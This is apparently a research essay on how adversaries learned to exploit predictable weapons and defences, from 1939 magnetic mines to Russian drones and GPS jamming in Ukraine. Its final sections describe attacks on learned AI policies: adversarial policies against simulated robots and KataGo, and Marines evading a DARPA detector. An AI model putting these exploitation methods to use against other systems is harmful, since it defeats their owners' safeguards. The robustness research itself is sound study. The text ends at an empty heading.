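In May 2026 Russia launched a record 8,150 drones. Ukraine stopped 94 percent of them, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026), which analyzes each month's attacks with a Ukrainian group called Information Resistance. In November Russia launched only 5,990, but Ukraine stopped a smaller share, 87 percent, so 808 got through, compared with 508 in May.

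Speed seems to be the main reason Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of Russian drones in July 2026. Russia has been replacing its propeller-driven drones with jets, mostly the Geran-4, which is about three times as fast as the Geran-2 and can fly much higher. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, attributes most of the fall in the interception rate, from 90.1 to 86.8 percent, to faster drones. OBOZ.UA gives a July rate of 90 percent, based on fewer launches, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

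Ukraine stops a smaller share of jet-powered drones than of ordinary Shaheds, according to figures from its General Staff. In October, it stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds and 66 percent of jet-powered drones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The overall rate was 75 percent, so about 60 percent of the drones must have been jet-powered. In the week of 22 to 28 November, 255 of 1,126 jet-powered drones got through, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Only about 70 of the nearly 800 other drones, including decoys, did.

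These figures can't be combined with OBOZ.UA's. For October, the General Staff counts 6,473 attack drones, while OBOZ.UA counts 6,076 drones, including decoys. They also disagree about whether Ukraine stopped 75 or 88 percent that month, although both figures come from the Ukrainian side.

Jet-powered drones should make Russia's existing decoys less useful. A plywood Gerbera can imitate a slow Geran-2, but an operator who can see a target's speed will not mistake it for a jet. Russia has been using proportionally fewer decoys. They made up about half of its drones in October 2024 and 42 percent a year later. In April 2026, 4,335 of 6,583 drones were armed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), so 34 percent were decoys. An analyst quoted in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) estimated 30 to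 40 percent that May. In the last full week of November, decoys and ordinary Shaheds together made up only about 41 percent of the drones.

The share was falling before jets became common, so their speed can't be the whole explanation. Russia may also have decided that launching more warheads was more useful than giving air defenses more targets to shoot at.

### How both sides adapted

Ukraine's cheapest defense against the first Shaheds was the mobile gun team, which could drive to a drone's expected route and shoot it down without using a missile. Russia responded by flying the drones higher. Cherniak said in July 2024 that the new foam drones could fly at 1,000 meters, out of reach of machine guns, and by that autumn many drones were crossing the country at 2,000 to 3,000 meters before descending toward their targets. Leaked videos suggested that Ukraine was using helicopters to shoot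 down the high-flying drones.

By the end of 2025, Ukrainian intelligence had reported that Russia had fitted an R-60, an old Soviet air-to-air missile, to a Geran-2 to attack the aircraft and helicopters that hunt drones (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russian Geran drone armed with missile*). In January 2026 the Ukrainians found a portable anti-aircraft missile mounted on a Shahed. Welsch points out that this missile could fire in only one direction, so an interceptor drone could approach from behind. Even a few armed Gerans could make helicopter crews more cautious, just as a few armed Gerberas had made gunners wary of drones they might otherwise have ignored.

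Interceptor drones have become one of Ukraine's main hopes because they are cheap enough to use against cheap targets. Russia has started to adapt to them too. According to ISW, most of its Supercam reconnaissance drones now carry a receiver that detects an interceptor's radio signals. The Supercam then turns away and jams the interceptor's video. This tactic exploits the interceptor's predictable need to exchange signals with its operator, much as a missile crew has to transmit to guide its missile.

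Speed was a more serious problem. In July 2026, analysts cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's drone barrages slowed in June* (2026) warned that Ukraine's cheap interceptors couldn't reach the jet drones. Anokhin had already mentioned reports of Ukraine's Sting interceptor shooting down jets. According to the General Staff, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of jets in the last full week of November, up from 66 percent in October, which suggests that the defenders are catching up. A single week can be misleading, though, and on the following night Ukraine stopped only 101 of 140 drones, most of them jets.

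Ukraine has not found a comparable substitute for its scarce interceptor missiles. It has to save Patriots for ballistic missiles, and in July 2026 it stopped only 28 percent of ballistic missiles and 68 percent of cruise missiles. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia had prioritized missile production since the spring to exploit this shortage. Russia fired 376 missiles that July, the most in any month of the war by Welsch's count. Drones accounted for about 40 percent of the destruction in 2025 but only 28 percent in July 2026. Russia could discover this weakness without decoys or reconnaissance because Ukraine has often asked publicly for more interceptors. At the end of November, President Zelensky was still waiting to hear when partners would deliver the missiles they had promised.

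Ukraine has also tried to reduce attacks by bombing the factories that make the drones. Welsch credits these strikes with a steady decline in Russian launches from August 2025. But by Anokhin's monthly totals, launches fell to 4,128 in August, then rose to 5,643 in September and stayed above 5,000 for the rest of the year. The monthly record, set in May 2026, was twice the August total. The strikes may have slowed production for a time, but they didn't stop it from growing.

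### Ukrainian drones over Russia

Ukraine uses decoys too. H I Sutton describes one with a fuselage made from plastic pipe, which is transparent to radar, and a reflector inside the tail. It has crude wings, a small electric motor in the nose and no warhead, though it may carry a charge to destroy itself. The motor probably couldn't take it far into Russia with the long-range drones, so it may be more useful near the front.

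Ukraine's security service claims that Ukrainian strikes on Russian radars and launchers have opened corridors for the country's long-range drones. If so, one could plausibly be in the Bryansk region, where the service says it hit two S-400 launchers.

Russia's defense ministry named Bryansk 656 times in its 2026 reports of drones shot down, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Only Belgorod and Kursk, two other border regions, appeared more often. This is consistent with many drones crossing Bryansk, but it also suggests Russian crews there are still shooting them down. The strikes may have thinned the defenses without opening a safe route for drones.

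Some evidence suggests that Russia's defenses improved in 2025. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) counted the drones that Russia shot down and those that crashed or reached a target. Through late November, the total was 33 percent higher than a year earlier, but the number shot down was 52 percent higher. Russia shot down an average of about nine drones a day in 2025, while about 11 a day crashed or hit something. By these figures, the share shot down rose from about 39 to 45 percent.

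The improvement may be smaller than it appears. If Ukraine sent more decoys, Russian crews would have shot down more drones without protecting anything better. The newspaper also seems to count far fewer drones than Russia's defense ministry, which claimed to have shot down an average of 118 a day at the beginning of 2026 and 537 a day by November, with 1,441 in a single night. The ministry doesn't say how many drones Ukraine launched, so there is no way to tell from its figures whether a larger share is getting through.

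Ukrainian drones still get through. In the summer of 2026 they hit at least 24 oil and fuel facilities and 20 sites belonging to the online retailer Wildberries, according to Welsch. He adds that Russia now has to keep more and more of its forces far behind the front to defend against the drones.

### Israel and Iran

In June 2025, Israel used small drones to attack Iranian air defenses directly, rather than to draw their fire or overload them. Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled drones and missiles into hidden bases inside Iran. *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how these weapons were used against Iranian air defenses from close range on 13 June. A long-range battery can engage an aircraft flying toward it, but it has almost no protection against a swarm of drones launched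 nearby. Iran had expected attacks from outside the country, and most of its defenses were useless against an attack from inside it.

Israel also killed the commanders of the force that ran Iran's strategic air defenses. Iran's system was centralized, so their deaths probably kept lower-level officers from making decisions. Over the next 24 hours, manned and unmanned Israeli aircraft made nearly 200 flights and struck about 100 targets. Israel declared air superiority on the fourth day and lost no manned aircraft in the 12-day war. One Israeli navigator claimed that Iran hadn't fired any surface-to-air missiles. He could have been wrong about the country as a whole, but if Iranian crews fired so little, decoys meant to make them use up their missiles would have achieved nothing.

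Israel had many other advantages. Its air force had trained against the S-300, Iran's best air defense system, since 2007, and its intelligence officers had been updating a detailed target list since November 2024. Much of Iran's equipment was obsolete or poorly connected. The drones clearly helped, but Israel might well have won control of the air without them, only more slowly and with greater losses.

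CSIS compares Israel's campaign with Russia's first attacks on Ukraine in February 2022. Both attackers had detailed target lists at the start, but Israel kept its list up to date. Russia struck more than 75 percent of Ukraine's air defense sites within days, but many of the launchers had already moved, some after American warnings and some years earlier. Russia planned its targets only once every 24 hours, which was too slow to catch mobile batteries. Ukrainian crews also switched their radars on and off to avoid anti-radiation missiles. By the ninth day, Ukraine had restored enough of its defenses to end Russia's control of the air.

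Iran's attacks on Israel were more like Russia's attacks on Ukraine. In April 2024 Iran sent drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles together, and Israel and its partners intercepted most of them. Tehran is nearly 1,000 miles (1,600 km) from the nearest Israeli air base, so a Shahed, which flies at less than 300 km/h, would need more than five hours to get there. This gives fighters plenty of time to find it. Drones in Ukraine seem to do best on short flights, which aren't possible from Iran to Israel.

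Kuwait is much closer to Iran, and its defenses were facing a mixed Iranian attack when they mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during the 2026 American war against Iran.

Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* examines how the war in the Gulf also affected Ukrainian air defense. Patriot missiles are already in short supply, and any that American or allied crews fire over the Gulf can't go to Ukraine.

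## How quickly fixed responses were learned and defeated

In most of the cases so far, the adversary predicted people, who could have noticed and changed their behavior. A mine or a homing torpedo instead applies the same rule to whatever its sensor detects until someone builds a new version, so it is easier to say what the other side had to learn and when it succeeded.

### The magnetic mine, 1939

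An ordinary moored mine explodes when a ship touches it. In the autumn of 1939, Germany laid magnetic mines on the seabed in shallow water off Britain. These exploded when a large mass of iron passing nearby moved a magnetic needle. *The magnetic mine*, a web page about the naval scientist Charles Goodeve, explains that they worked because a steel hull concentrates the earth's magnetic field.

*Fighting the Secret Weapons*, a wartime British account of minesweeping, reports that the first ship lost to a mine sank on 10 September. A prisoner later revealed that German submarines were laying magnetic mines. The navy tried magnetized bars towed along the seabed, large electromagnets, barges carrying coils of wire, and aircraft. A magnetic mine exploded in the Bristol Channel, but no method worked well. Between 18 and 22 November, mines struck fifteen merchant ships.

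The British already understood the principle of magnetic mines. They had laid them in the First World War and were developing new ones. But they didn't know the details of the German mechanism, including how strong a magnetic field would set it off and how long the field had to last.

On the night of 22 November, sentries saw a German aircraft drop something into shallow water at Shoeburyness, on the Thames Estuary. (The Australian War Memorial dates the drop to the 23rd.) At low tide the next day, Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry and Chief Petty Officer C.E. Baldwin approached the mine with nonmagnetic tools and removed its detonators. The mine reached HMS Vernon, the navy's mine research establishment, on the 24th, and specialists there worked out its mechanism in twelve hours.

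The British then developed a sweep in which two vessels towed long cables and sent pulses of current through them, creating a field that set off the mines. According to TIME, the Admiralty later claimed to have had a completely successful sweep within a month of the capture. Ships could also protect themselves by degaussing, or running a current through a cable around the hull to cancel the ship's magnetism. The Engineer's *November 1945* reports that British scientists had laid the groundwork for this before the war while designing their own mines. At one point the navy was using 1,200 miles of cable a week.

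The exact date degaussing became effective is unclear, but *German Who Foiled the Magnetic Mine*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 26 June 1940, treats the danger as much reduced. Hans Langsdorff, captain of the German warship *Graf Spee*, had told a prisoner that the British would have to start where Germany had begun eight years earlier. By the Admiralty's account, the British needed about three and a half months from the first sinking. Germany later began laying mines triggered by the sound of a ship.

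### The acoustic torpedo, 1943

The German T-5 torpedo steered toward noise, normally a ship's propellers. It ran straight for its first 500 meters so it wouldn't turn on the submarine that fired it. Two underwater microphones then controlled the rudder. When one produced a sufficiently stronger signal than the other, the rudder swung fully to that side. On shots from ahead of the target, the rudder stayed there until the other side became louder.

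*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of an American study of antisubmarine warfare, describes several defenses. A ship that slowed from 15 knots to 7 cut the torpedo's homing range to about a fifth, but became an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. A ship making more than 20 knots could usually outrun it, but few were fast enough. The main defense was to tow a louder noise source about 200 yards behind the ship.

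The Allies already had a noisemaker for sweeping sound-triggered mines. Water flowing between two parallel steel bars knocked them together. In early 1943, intelligence indicated that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo, and by July the United States was producing a version of the noisemaker to use against torpedoes. That summer, prisoners said submarines would use the torpedo mainly against convoy escorts. The Allies had not thought of this, because escorts were small, fast and hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes.

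German submarines first used the torpedo on 20 to 22 September 1943, against two convoys crossing the Atlantic together. They sank six merchant ships and three escorts, at least two of the escorts with acoustic torpedoes. Canada began experimenting with a noisemaker on 21 September, according to Legion Magazine, and familyheritage.ca's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* reports that the Canadian navy had one within five days. American equipment came into general use on the larger escorts around January 1944.

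The British wanted to tow two noisemakers side by side, while the Americans chose one. They disagreed about what would happen after a torpedo reached a noisemaker from behind, passed over it and headed toward the ship. If the torpedo's microphones couldn't detect sound from astern, it would lose the noisemaker and steer for the propellers, unless a second noisemaker off to one side drew it back. If the microphones worked in all directions, one noisemaker was enough. One was also much easier to build and tow, and most of the evidence at the time suggested it would do.

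In June 1944 the U.S. Navy captured a submarine with two T-5 torpedoes aboard. Tests showed that their microphones' response to sound from astern was 42 decibels weaker than their best response, a factor of roughly 16,000 in power. This raised doubts about the American design, which used a single noisemaker, because a torpedo that passed the noisemaker would barely hear it. But in twenty trial runs that October, a single noisemaker gave good protection because the torpedo weaved widely from side to side behind it.

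The Allies defeated the torpedo's steering rule before they fully understood it, and analysts could explain the weave only after the war. With ordinary ship noise, a difference of 2 or 3 decibels between the microphones was enough to move the rudder. The loud clattering of the bars raised that threshold to more than 12 decibels, and the two signals never differed by that much, so the rudder stayed where it was. The torpedo kept turning until the noisemaker was well off to one side and the signal had weakened.

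### Heat-seeking missiles and flares

Early heat-seeking missiles steered toward the strongest infrared source in view, usually a jet's exhaust. Taiwanese pilots first used the American Sidewinder in combat in September 1958, against Chinese MiGs. By the usual account, one missile lodged in a MiG without exploding, and Soviet engineers used it to build a copy rather than a countermeasure. The MiG-21s in Operation Bolo carried the copy.

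Early heat-seeking missiles steered toward the brightest heat source, so a flare that burned more brightly than the engine could draw them off while the aircraft turned away. The first effective countermeasure is hard to date, since pilots could sometimes escape early missiles by turning hard or flying toward the sun. American crews over South Vietnam were dropping flares by 1972, when they faced the shoulder-fired SA-7. Missile designers responded with seekers that could reject flares, for example by comparing two infrared wavelengths or ignoring a source that suddenly appeared and fell away.

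### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

A satellite-guided shell or bomb flies to coordinates entered before launch, using satellite signals to correct its course. These signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out, and a spoofer can replace them with false ones that give the weapon the wrong position.

In early 2023, more than half of Ukraine's GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets. Over the next several months the share fell below 10 percent. The Ukrainians blamed Russian jamming and stopped using the shells. These are the best figures on how quickly accuracy fell, and they come from confidential Ukrainian assessments that the Washington Post obtained in 2024 (reprinted by the Sun Journal). The New York Times also saw one of the assessments, according to the Japan Times (2024). This supports their authenticity but doesn't provide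 a second measurement.

In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) gave Congress a more dramatic account, in which the Excalibur's success rate fell from 70 to 6 percent after six weeks. He attributed this account to the British researcher Jack Watling. But Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024) quotes Patt as saying the fall took "a few months," which agrees better with the Ukrainian assessment.

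The assessment cautions that Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that observers didn't see many of them land. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that didn't use GPS, and the Ukrainians couldn't explain why. Jamming was probably the main cause of the Excalibur's decline, but the 10 percent figure is rough and may partly reflect other causes.

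Ukraine began using JDAMs, American guidance kits for aircraft bombs, in February 2023. Within weeks some were missing by up to three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers supplied an improved version in May, but Russia increased its jamming, and accuracy reached a new low in July. Even so, the hit rate was above 60 percent for much of the year.

Russia had the same problem with its own glide bombs. In early 2025 Fighterbomber, an unofficial Russian air force channel, admitted that the bombs' "golden era" had been short, Euromaidan Press reported that March. Russia then fitted better antennas, which combine signals from several elements to filter out interference from particular directions. Antennas with more elements can cancel interference from more jammers. Russia moved from four elements to 16, and to pairs of 16-element antennas, with wider use beginning in late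 2025 and early 2026.

The Ukrainian publication Texty.org.ua tried to measure the result from satellite photographs, in a study summarized by UNIAN. In an area bombed in 2025, craters appeared in tree lines, where Ukrainian troops often shelter, 1.3 times as often as expected by chance. In a different area in 2026, the figure ranged from almost 2 to about 3.5. The comparison is uncertain because Russian pilots may have had different targets in each area. But a Ukrainian soldier also described the bombs as much more accurate in 2026, and the change fits the timing of the new antennas.

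Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, perhaps because Ukrainian jamming was improving. The developers of Lima-Quant, a new Ukrainian jammer, told Forbes that it had reduced the effectiveness of glide bombs to zero, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina a dezvoltat un nou sistem de război electronic*. They cited a month in which 869 bombs lightly wounded eight soldiers along 700 km of front. However, they were describing their own product, and the crater study suggests that jamming was not this successful along the whole front.

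### Comparing the cases

In the table, time to exploit runs from when a regularity appeared, or when the adversary first encountered it, to when the adversary first exploited it effectively. Time to repair runs from that first effective exploitation to when the victim made an effective change. Most of these times are approximate.

| Case | Regularity | How it was learned | Time to exploit | Time to repair |
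|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine, 1939 | Exploded near a magnetized hull | Recovered mine | 3.5 months | About a year, with sound triggers |
| Acoustic torpedo, 1943 | Steered toward the louder side | Intelligence, prisoners, later capture | Days to months | Not repaired by 1945 |
| Heat-seeking missiles, 1958 | Steered toward the strongest heat | Known principle, captured missiles | Up to 14 years for flares | Years, with new seekers |
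| Excalibur shells, 2023 | Relied on satellite signals | Probably repeated use | Several months | Not repaired by spring 2024 |
| JDAM bombs, 2023 | Relied on satellite signals | Probably repeated use | Weeks | 3 months, but only briefly |
| Russian glide bombs, 2024 | Relied on satellite signals | Repeated use | About a year | Up to a year |
| German night-fighter boxes | Few interceptions at once | Loss records, captured radar parts | 5 months | 14 months |
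| Iraqi radar crews, 1991 | Transmitted at apparent aircraft | Recordings, French data | Months | Days, by staying silent |
| North Vietnamese missile crews | Had to transmit before and after firing | Airborne receivers | 5 months | Partly repaired by 1970 |
| MiG controllers, 1967 | Attacked apparent F-105s | Pilots' experience | Months | Nearly 8 months |
| Israeli tanks, 1973 | Counterattacked with little infantry | The 1967 war | 6 years | Days to weeks |
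| Syrian batteries, 1982 | Stayed put and transmitted often | Drones | Just over a year | 2 weeks for some batteries |
| F-117 flights, 1999 | Similar routes and hours | Alarms, radio, perhaps spies | 4 nights | Unclear |
| Patrols in Iraq and Afghanistan | Few usable roads | Watching bases and roads | Varied | Never fully repaired |
| Ukrainian air defense | Fired at unidentified drones | Raids, cameras on drones | Under 2 years | Not repaired by late 2026 |

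The times in the columns include preparation as well as learning. Egypt probably understood how Israeli tanks fought before the six years were up, but it also needed time to train an army and choose when to attack. The five months in 1942 include the time Bomber Command needed to install its navigation sets and gather a thousand aircraft.

### What made learning and repair faster

Capturing a weapon helped most when the countermeasure depended on the details of how it worked. The British lost ships to magnetic mines for more than ten weeks while they improvised sweeps, but once they had a mine, they understood its mechanism in half a day. They would probably have taken longer if they hadn't already been developing magnetic mines themselves. Capture mattered much less against the T-5 acoustic torpedo, because a noisemaker only had to be louder than the ship. Escorts had been towing noisemakers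 for months before the Allies examined a working T-5. Capture also mattered little against the German night-fighter boxes.

Repeated encounters also sped up learning if the learner could see the results. Russian jamming crews could turn on a transmitter and watch where the next shell or bomb landed. Patt says that new weapons in Ukraine are most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. That estimate fits the JDAM fairly well but is too short for some of the other weapons.

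Neither side could see much at sea, so escort crews usually couldn't tell when their noisemaker had drawn off a torpedo, and German crews overestimated their successes. These overestimates would have given the German navy little reason to redesign the torpedo. After the September 1943 battle, the crews claimed twelve escorts sunk, four times the real number. Their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, concluded that attacks on convoys were practical again, according to familyheritage.ca.

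Militaries could change a predictable response fastest when an order was enough. Iraqi crews could turn off their radars, Syrian batteries could move and Israeli commanders could send infantry with their tanks. Germany reportedly told its submarine crews to fire T-5 torpedoes only from almost directly behind the target when a noisemaker was near. Such orders often sacrificed part of the weapon's purpose. Changes also took longer when people needed new skills to carry them out, as with the North Vietnamese pilots who trained for months after Operation Bolo.

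New hardware usually took longer. Russia needed much of a year to fit better antennas to large numbers of glide bombs. Software can be updated faster, but only if someone close to the fighting can change it. Patt reports that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers were about 50 percent efficient, while those that relied on companies struggled to reach 20 percent, though the better units may also have been the ones that attracted programmers. A machine that had learned its behavior would need retraining instead of new code.

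A force had to understand why it was losing before it could deliberately fix the problem, but understanding alone was not enough. Syria blamed its Soviet weapons for its defeat in 1982, and its fighter pilots changed little. Bomber Command was slow to recognize why its losses were rising in 1943 and 1944. The Ukrainians identified the problem with the Excalibur shell within months, but an American company made it, so they couldn't fix it and could only stop firing it.

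How quickly victims fixed the problem seems to depend more on their ability to change than on how well they understood it. Israel and Ukraine both recognized what was going wrong, but Israel could change its tank tactics during the war. But fifteen cases with rough dates aren't enough to separate these causes reliably, especially since people choose cases like these for their outcomes.

### The cases that are missing

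Historians write about tricks that worked. If armies tried a hundred tricks and ten succeeded, a table like this one might include all ten successes and none of the failures, which would make predictable behavior look far more dangerous than it usually is.

The American torpedo study lacked the data to measure how well noisemakers protected ships. By the end of the war in Europe, analysts had recorded 51 probable T-5 hits, seven of them on ships towing noisemakers. Seven hits would suggest that noisemakers worked very well if the Germans had fired at 700 such ships, but very badly if they had fired at ten. Nobody knew how many they had fired at, because a torpedo that missed usually left no trace in Allied records. The analysts hoped that German records would eventually supply the number.

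Some failures did leave a record. The magnetized bars and electromagnets of autumn 1939 were a serious attempt to exploit the mine's fixed rule, but ships kept sinking. The first American attempt to pose as a lone reconnaissance aircraft after Operation Bolo also failed, but the disguise worked the next day, so historians remember the failure mainly as a prelude to success. Without the second flight, the failure might be recorded only in a squadron's log.

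Adversaries also sometimes fail to exploit a predictable feature they know about. The GBU-39, a small American bomb that Ukraine received in November 2023, also uses satellite guidance, which gave Russian forces reason to jam it. According to the Ukrainian assessments, nearly 90 percent of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets, while the ground-launched version proved ineffective, partly because of jamming. The assessments attributed the air-dropped version's success to its small size, which made it harder to detect. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to lose their effectiveness within a year, but in the spring of 2024 Russia had not yet found a reliable way to counter the air-dropped version.

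Secrecy also keeps some successes out of the record. *Fighting the Secret Weapons* omits how the navy defeated sound-triggered mines because the war was still going on. Quick corrections are probably missing too, since a force that noticed a dangerous habit and changed it in time suffered no defeat to investigate.

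## Which lessons hold for machines that learn their behavior

British specialists needed only half a day to work out the rule inside a captured magnetic mine, because German engineers had built the mine around one simple mechanism. A machine that has learned its behavior may have no such mechanism to find. Engineers let the machine act, usually in a simulation, and adjust it to favor actions that earn better scores. The result is a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that usually exists only as thousands or millions of numbers in a neural network. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drones, describes learned policies as a leading approach to controlling robots, including racing drones and walking machines.

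### Written rules and trained networks

Hand-coded logic can be easy to work out from outside. Suppose a battery's software labels anything above a certain speed as a missile, and an adversary knows only that this speed is between 400 and 1,200 km/h. If the adversary can send decoys at chosen speeds and watch the reaction, he could halve the range with each trial and narrow it to 25 km/h in five trials. But the owner can repair the rule by changing one number.

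A trained network may respond badly to combinations of inputs that nobody would think to test. A network with 24 inputs, each with only ten possible values, has a trillion trillion combinations. An attacker can't try them all, so he uses a second learning program that keeps varying its behavior and building on whatever works slightly better. The weak points can look absurd. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a study in which image-recognition networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines.

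Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, also points out that complicated hand-coded software can surprise its users. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Rigorous testing can cut errors to as few as one per 10,000 lines of code, but at that rate the F-35's 20 million lines would still contain about 2,000. Written and learned behavior therefore differ partly in degree. Still, a programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually correct that line, while a fault in a neural network has no single location.

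### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members, although no enemy was trying to deceive them. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and the other two were these shootdowns, or 18 percent of the total. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for matching equipment to the people who use it.)

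The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait. The Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which their computer recognized by fixed criteria. The Tornado's descent met those criteria, so the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's friendly identification signal didn't prevent the mistake, and the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry concluded that the criteria were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

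Accounts differ on the loss of the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley writes that the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, which draws on correspondence with Hawley, electromagnetic interference probably created a false missile track. The operator then brought the battery from standby to ready, either unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and the battery fired. The F/A-18 may have been nearby when the interceptor's seeker switched on. So only the loss of the Tornado is a clear case of a fixed classification rule failing.

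A very reliable rule can still cause such losses if it is applied often enough. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary of an inquiry by Pentagon advisers, compares the nine ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. If the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft were only one in 20,000 per flight, the expected number of losses would still be about two.

The Army was slow to correct Patriot's hand-coded logic, which should have been easy to fix because people had written the faulty criteria and could read them. According to Hawley, tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified targets, but software upgrades didn't fully address the problem and crews' training didn't cover it. The identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. When the Army tested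 new software after the war, Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them far too often. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems, which would mean the repair took years.

### Marines against a camera

The Pentagon's DARPA had a learned detector meant to recognize people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a test of the detector, drawing on Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the detector for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot carrying the detector without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

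The Marines found the weak point without a search program. The training data showed people walking, so the Marines moved in other ways. If they were the same squad that the machine had trained on, they knew exactly what the data contained. Engineers call this problem distributional shift: a machine meets conditions unlike those it trained on. People can often guess such failures in advance. A much cruder alarm that responded to any movement would presumably have caught the box.

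The story is a DARPA official's recollection of a single trial, and Scharre told the magazine that it didn't indicate what such systems could do by 2023. Engineers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data. But Scharre expects there will always be other cases they haven't included, and an enemy has a reason to look for them.

### Contests between simulated robots

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular learned policy fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated contests between two robots. In one, a runner tried to reach a finish line while a blocker tried to stop it. Other researchers had already trained the victim policies for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by playing them against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues held each victim fixed and trained an attacker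 against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many. The attacker could see what the victim did but had no access to the numbers in its network.

Holding the victim fixed makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Let T(s, a, v) describe what happens next when the contest is in state s, the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v. Normally the attacker has to allow for an opponent who may change how it chooses v. If the victim always follows a fixed policy π, the attacker faces only

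T′(s, a) = T(s, a, π(s))

The opponent's free choice has disappeared from the problem. The attacker can treat the victim as a fixed part of its surroundings, like gravity or friction, and learn by trial and error how to use it. (The real victims chose their actions partly at random, but the odds were fixed, so the argument still applies.)

The attacker stopped the runner in 86 percent of contests, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary blocker, and it never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all stopped the runner less than 1 percent of the time.

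Gleave and colleagues then hid the attacker's position from the runner. The runner won 99 percent of its contests against the attacker but lost 78 percent of those against an ordinary blocker. Information that normally helped the runner had also let the attacker control it. Syrian missile crews had a similar problem in 1982, when they needed their radars to find aircraft but the radars also showed them decoys.

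### KataGo

The robots in these contests weren't especially skilled, so a more capable policy might have been harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a much stronger system that was then the best publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players place stones to surround territory and can capture stones they enclose. KataGo learned by playing against itself and can beat the best human players.

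The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker secured a corner and left a few stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early and lost under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

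Wang and colleagues next added a hand-coded rule that kept KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It learned to draw KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This took much more computing, about 14 percent of KataGo's own training, and it worked even when KataGo searched far ahead:

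| Positions KataGo searched per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helped over the whole table, although chance could explain the difference between the last two rows, since each covers only 50 games. But more search isn't a practical defense, because searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on very good home computers.

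Human amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. But a Go expert on the research team studied its games, learned to trap KataGo the same way without a computer's help, and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A computer search had found the weak point, but a person could then describe and use it. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either flaw before.

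### What probing reveals

Probing a learned policy still reveals how it responds, though each probe may reveal less. Defenders in the historical cases could change their habits or fake their reactions if they noticed the probes, but a learned policy can't do either once its owner has frozen it. Gleave and colleagues note that freezing is standard practice for safety-critical systems, because retraining a model after testing it could introduce new faults. An attacker can therefore count on a reaction staying the same until the next update.

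In the speed example, five trials were enough for the attacker to predict how the battery would treat almost every speed, but a network's response to one approach may be a poor guide to its response to a slightly different one. Gleave and colleagues' attackers needed 20 million time steps. If a real encounter with an enemy drone supplied 1,000 steps, an air force would need 20,000 encounters, or ten a day for more than five years. It could not gather that much data through anything like ferret flights, so it would need a copy of the policy or a good simulation of it.

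### Whether anyone notices the trick

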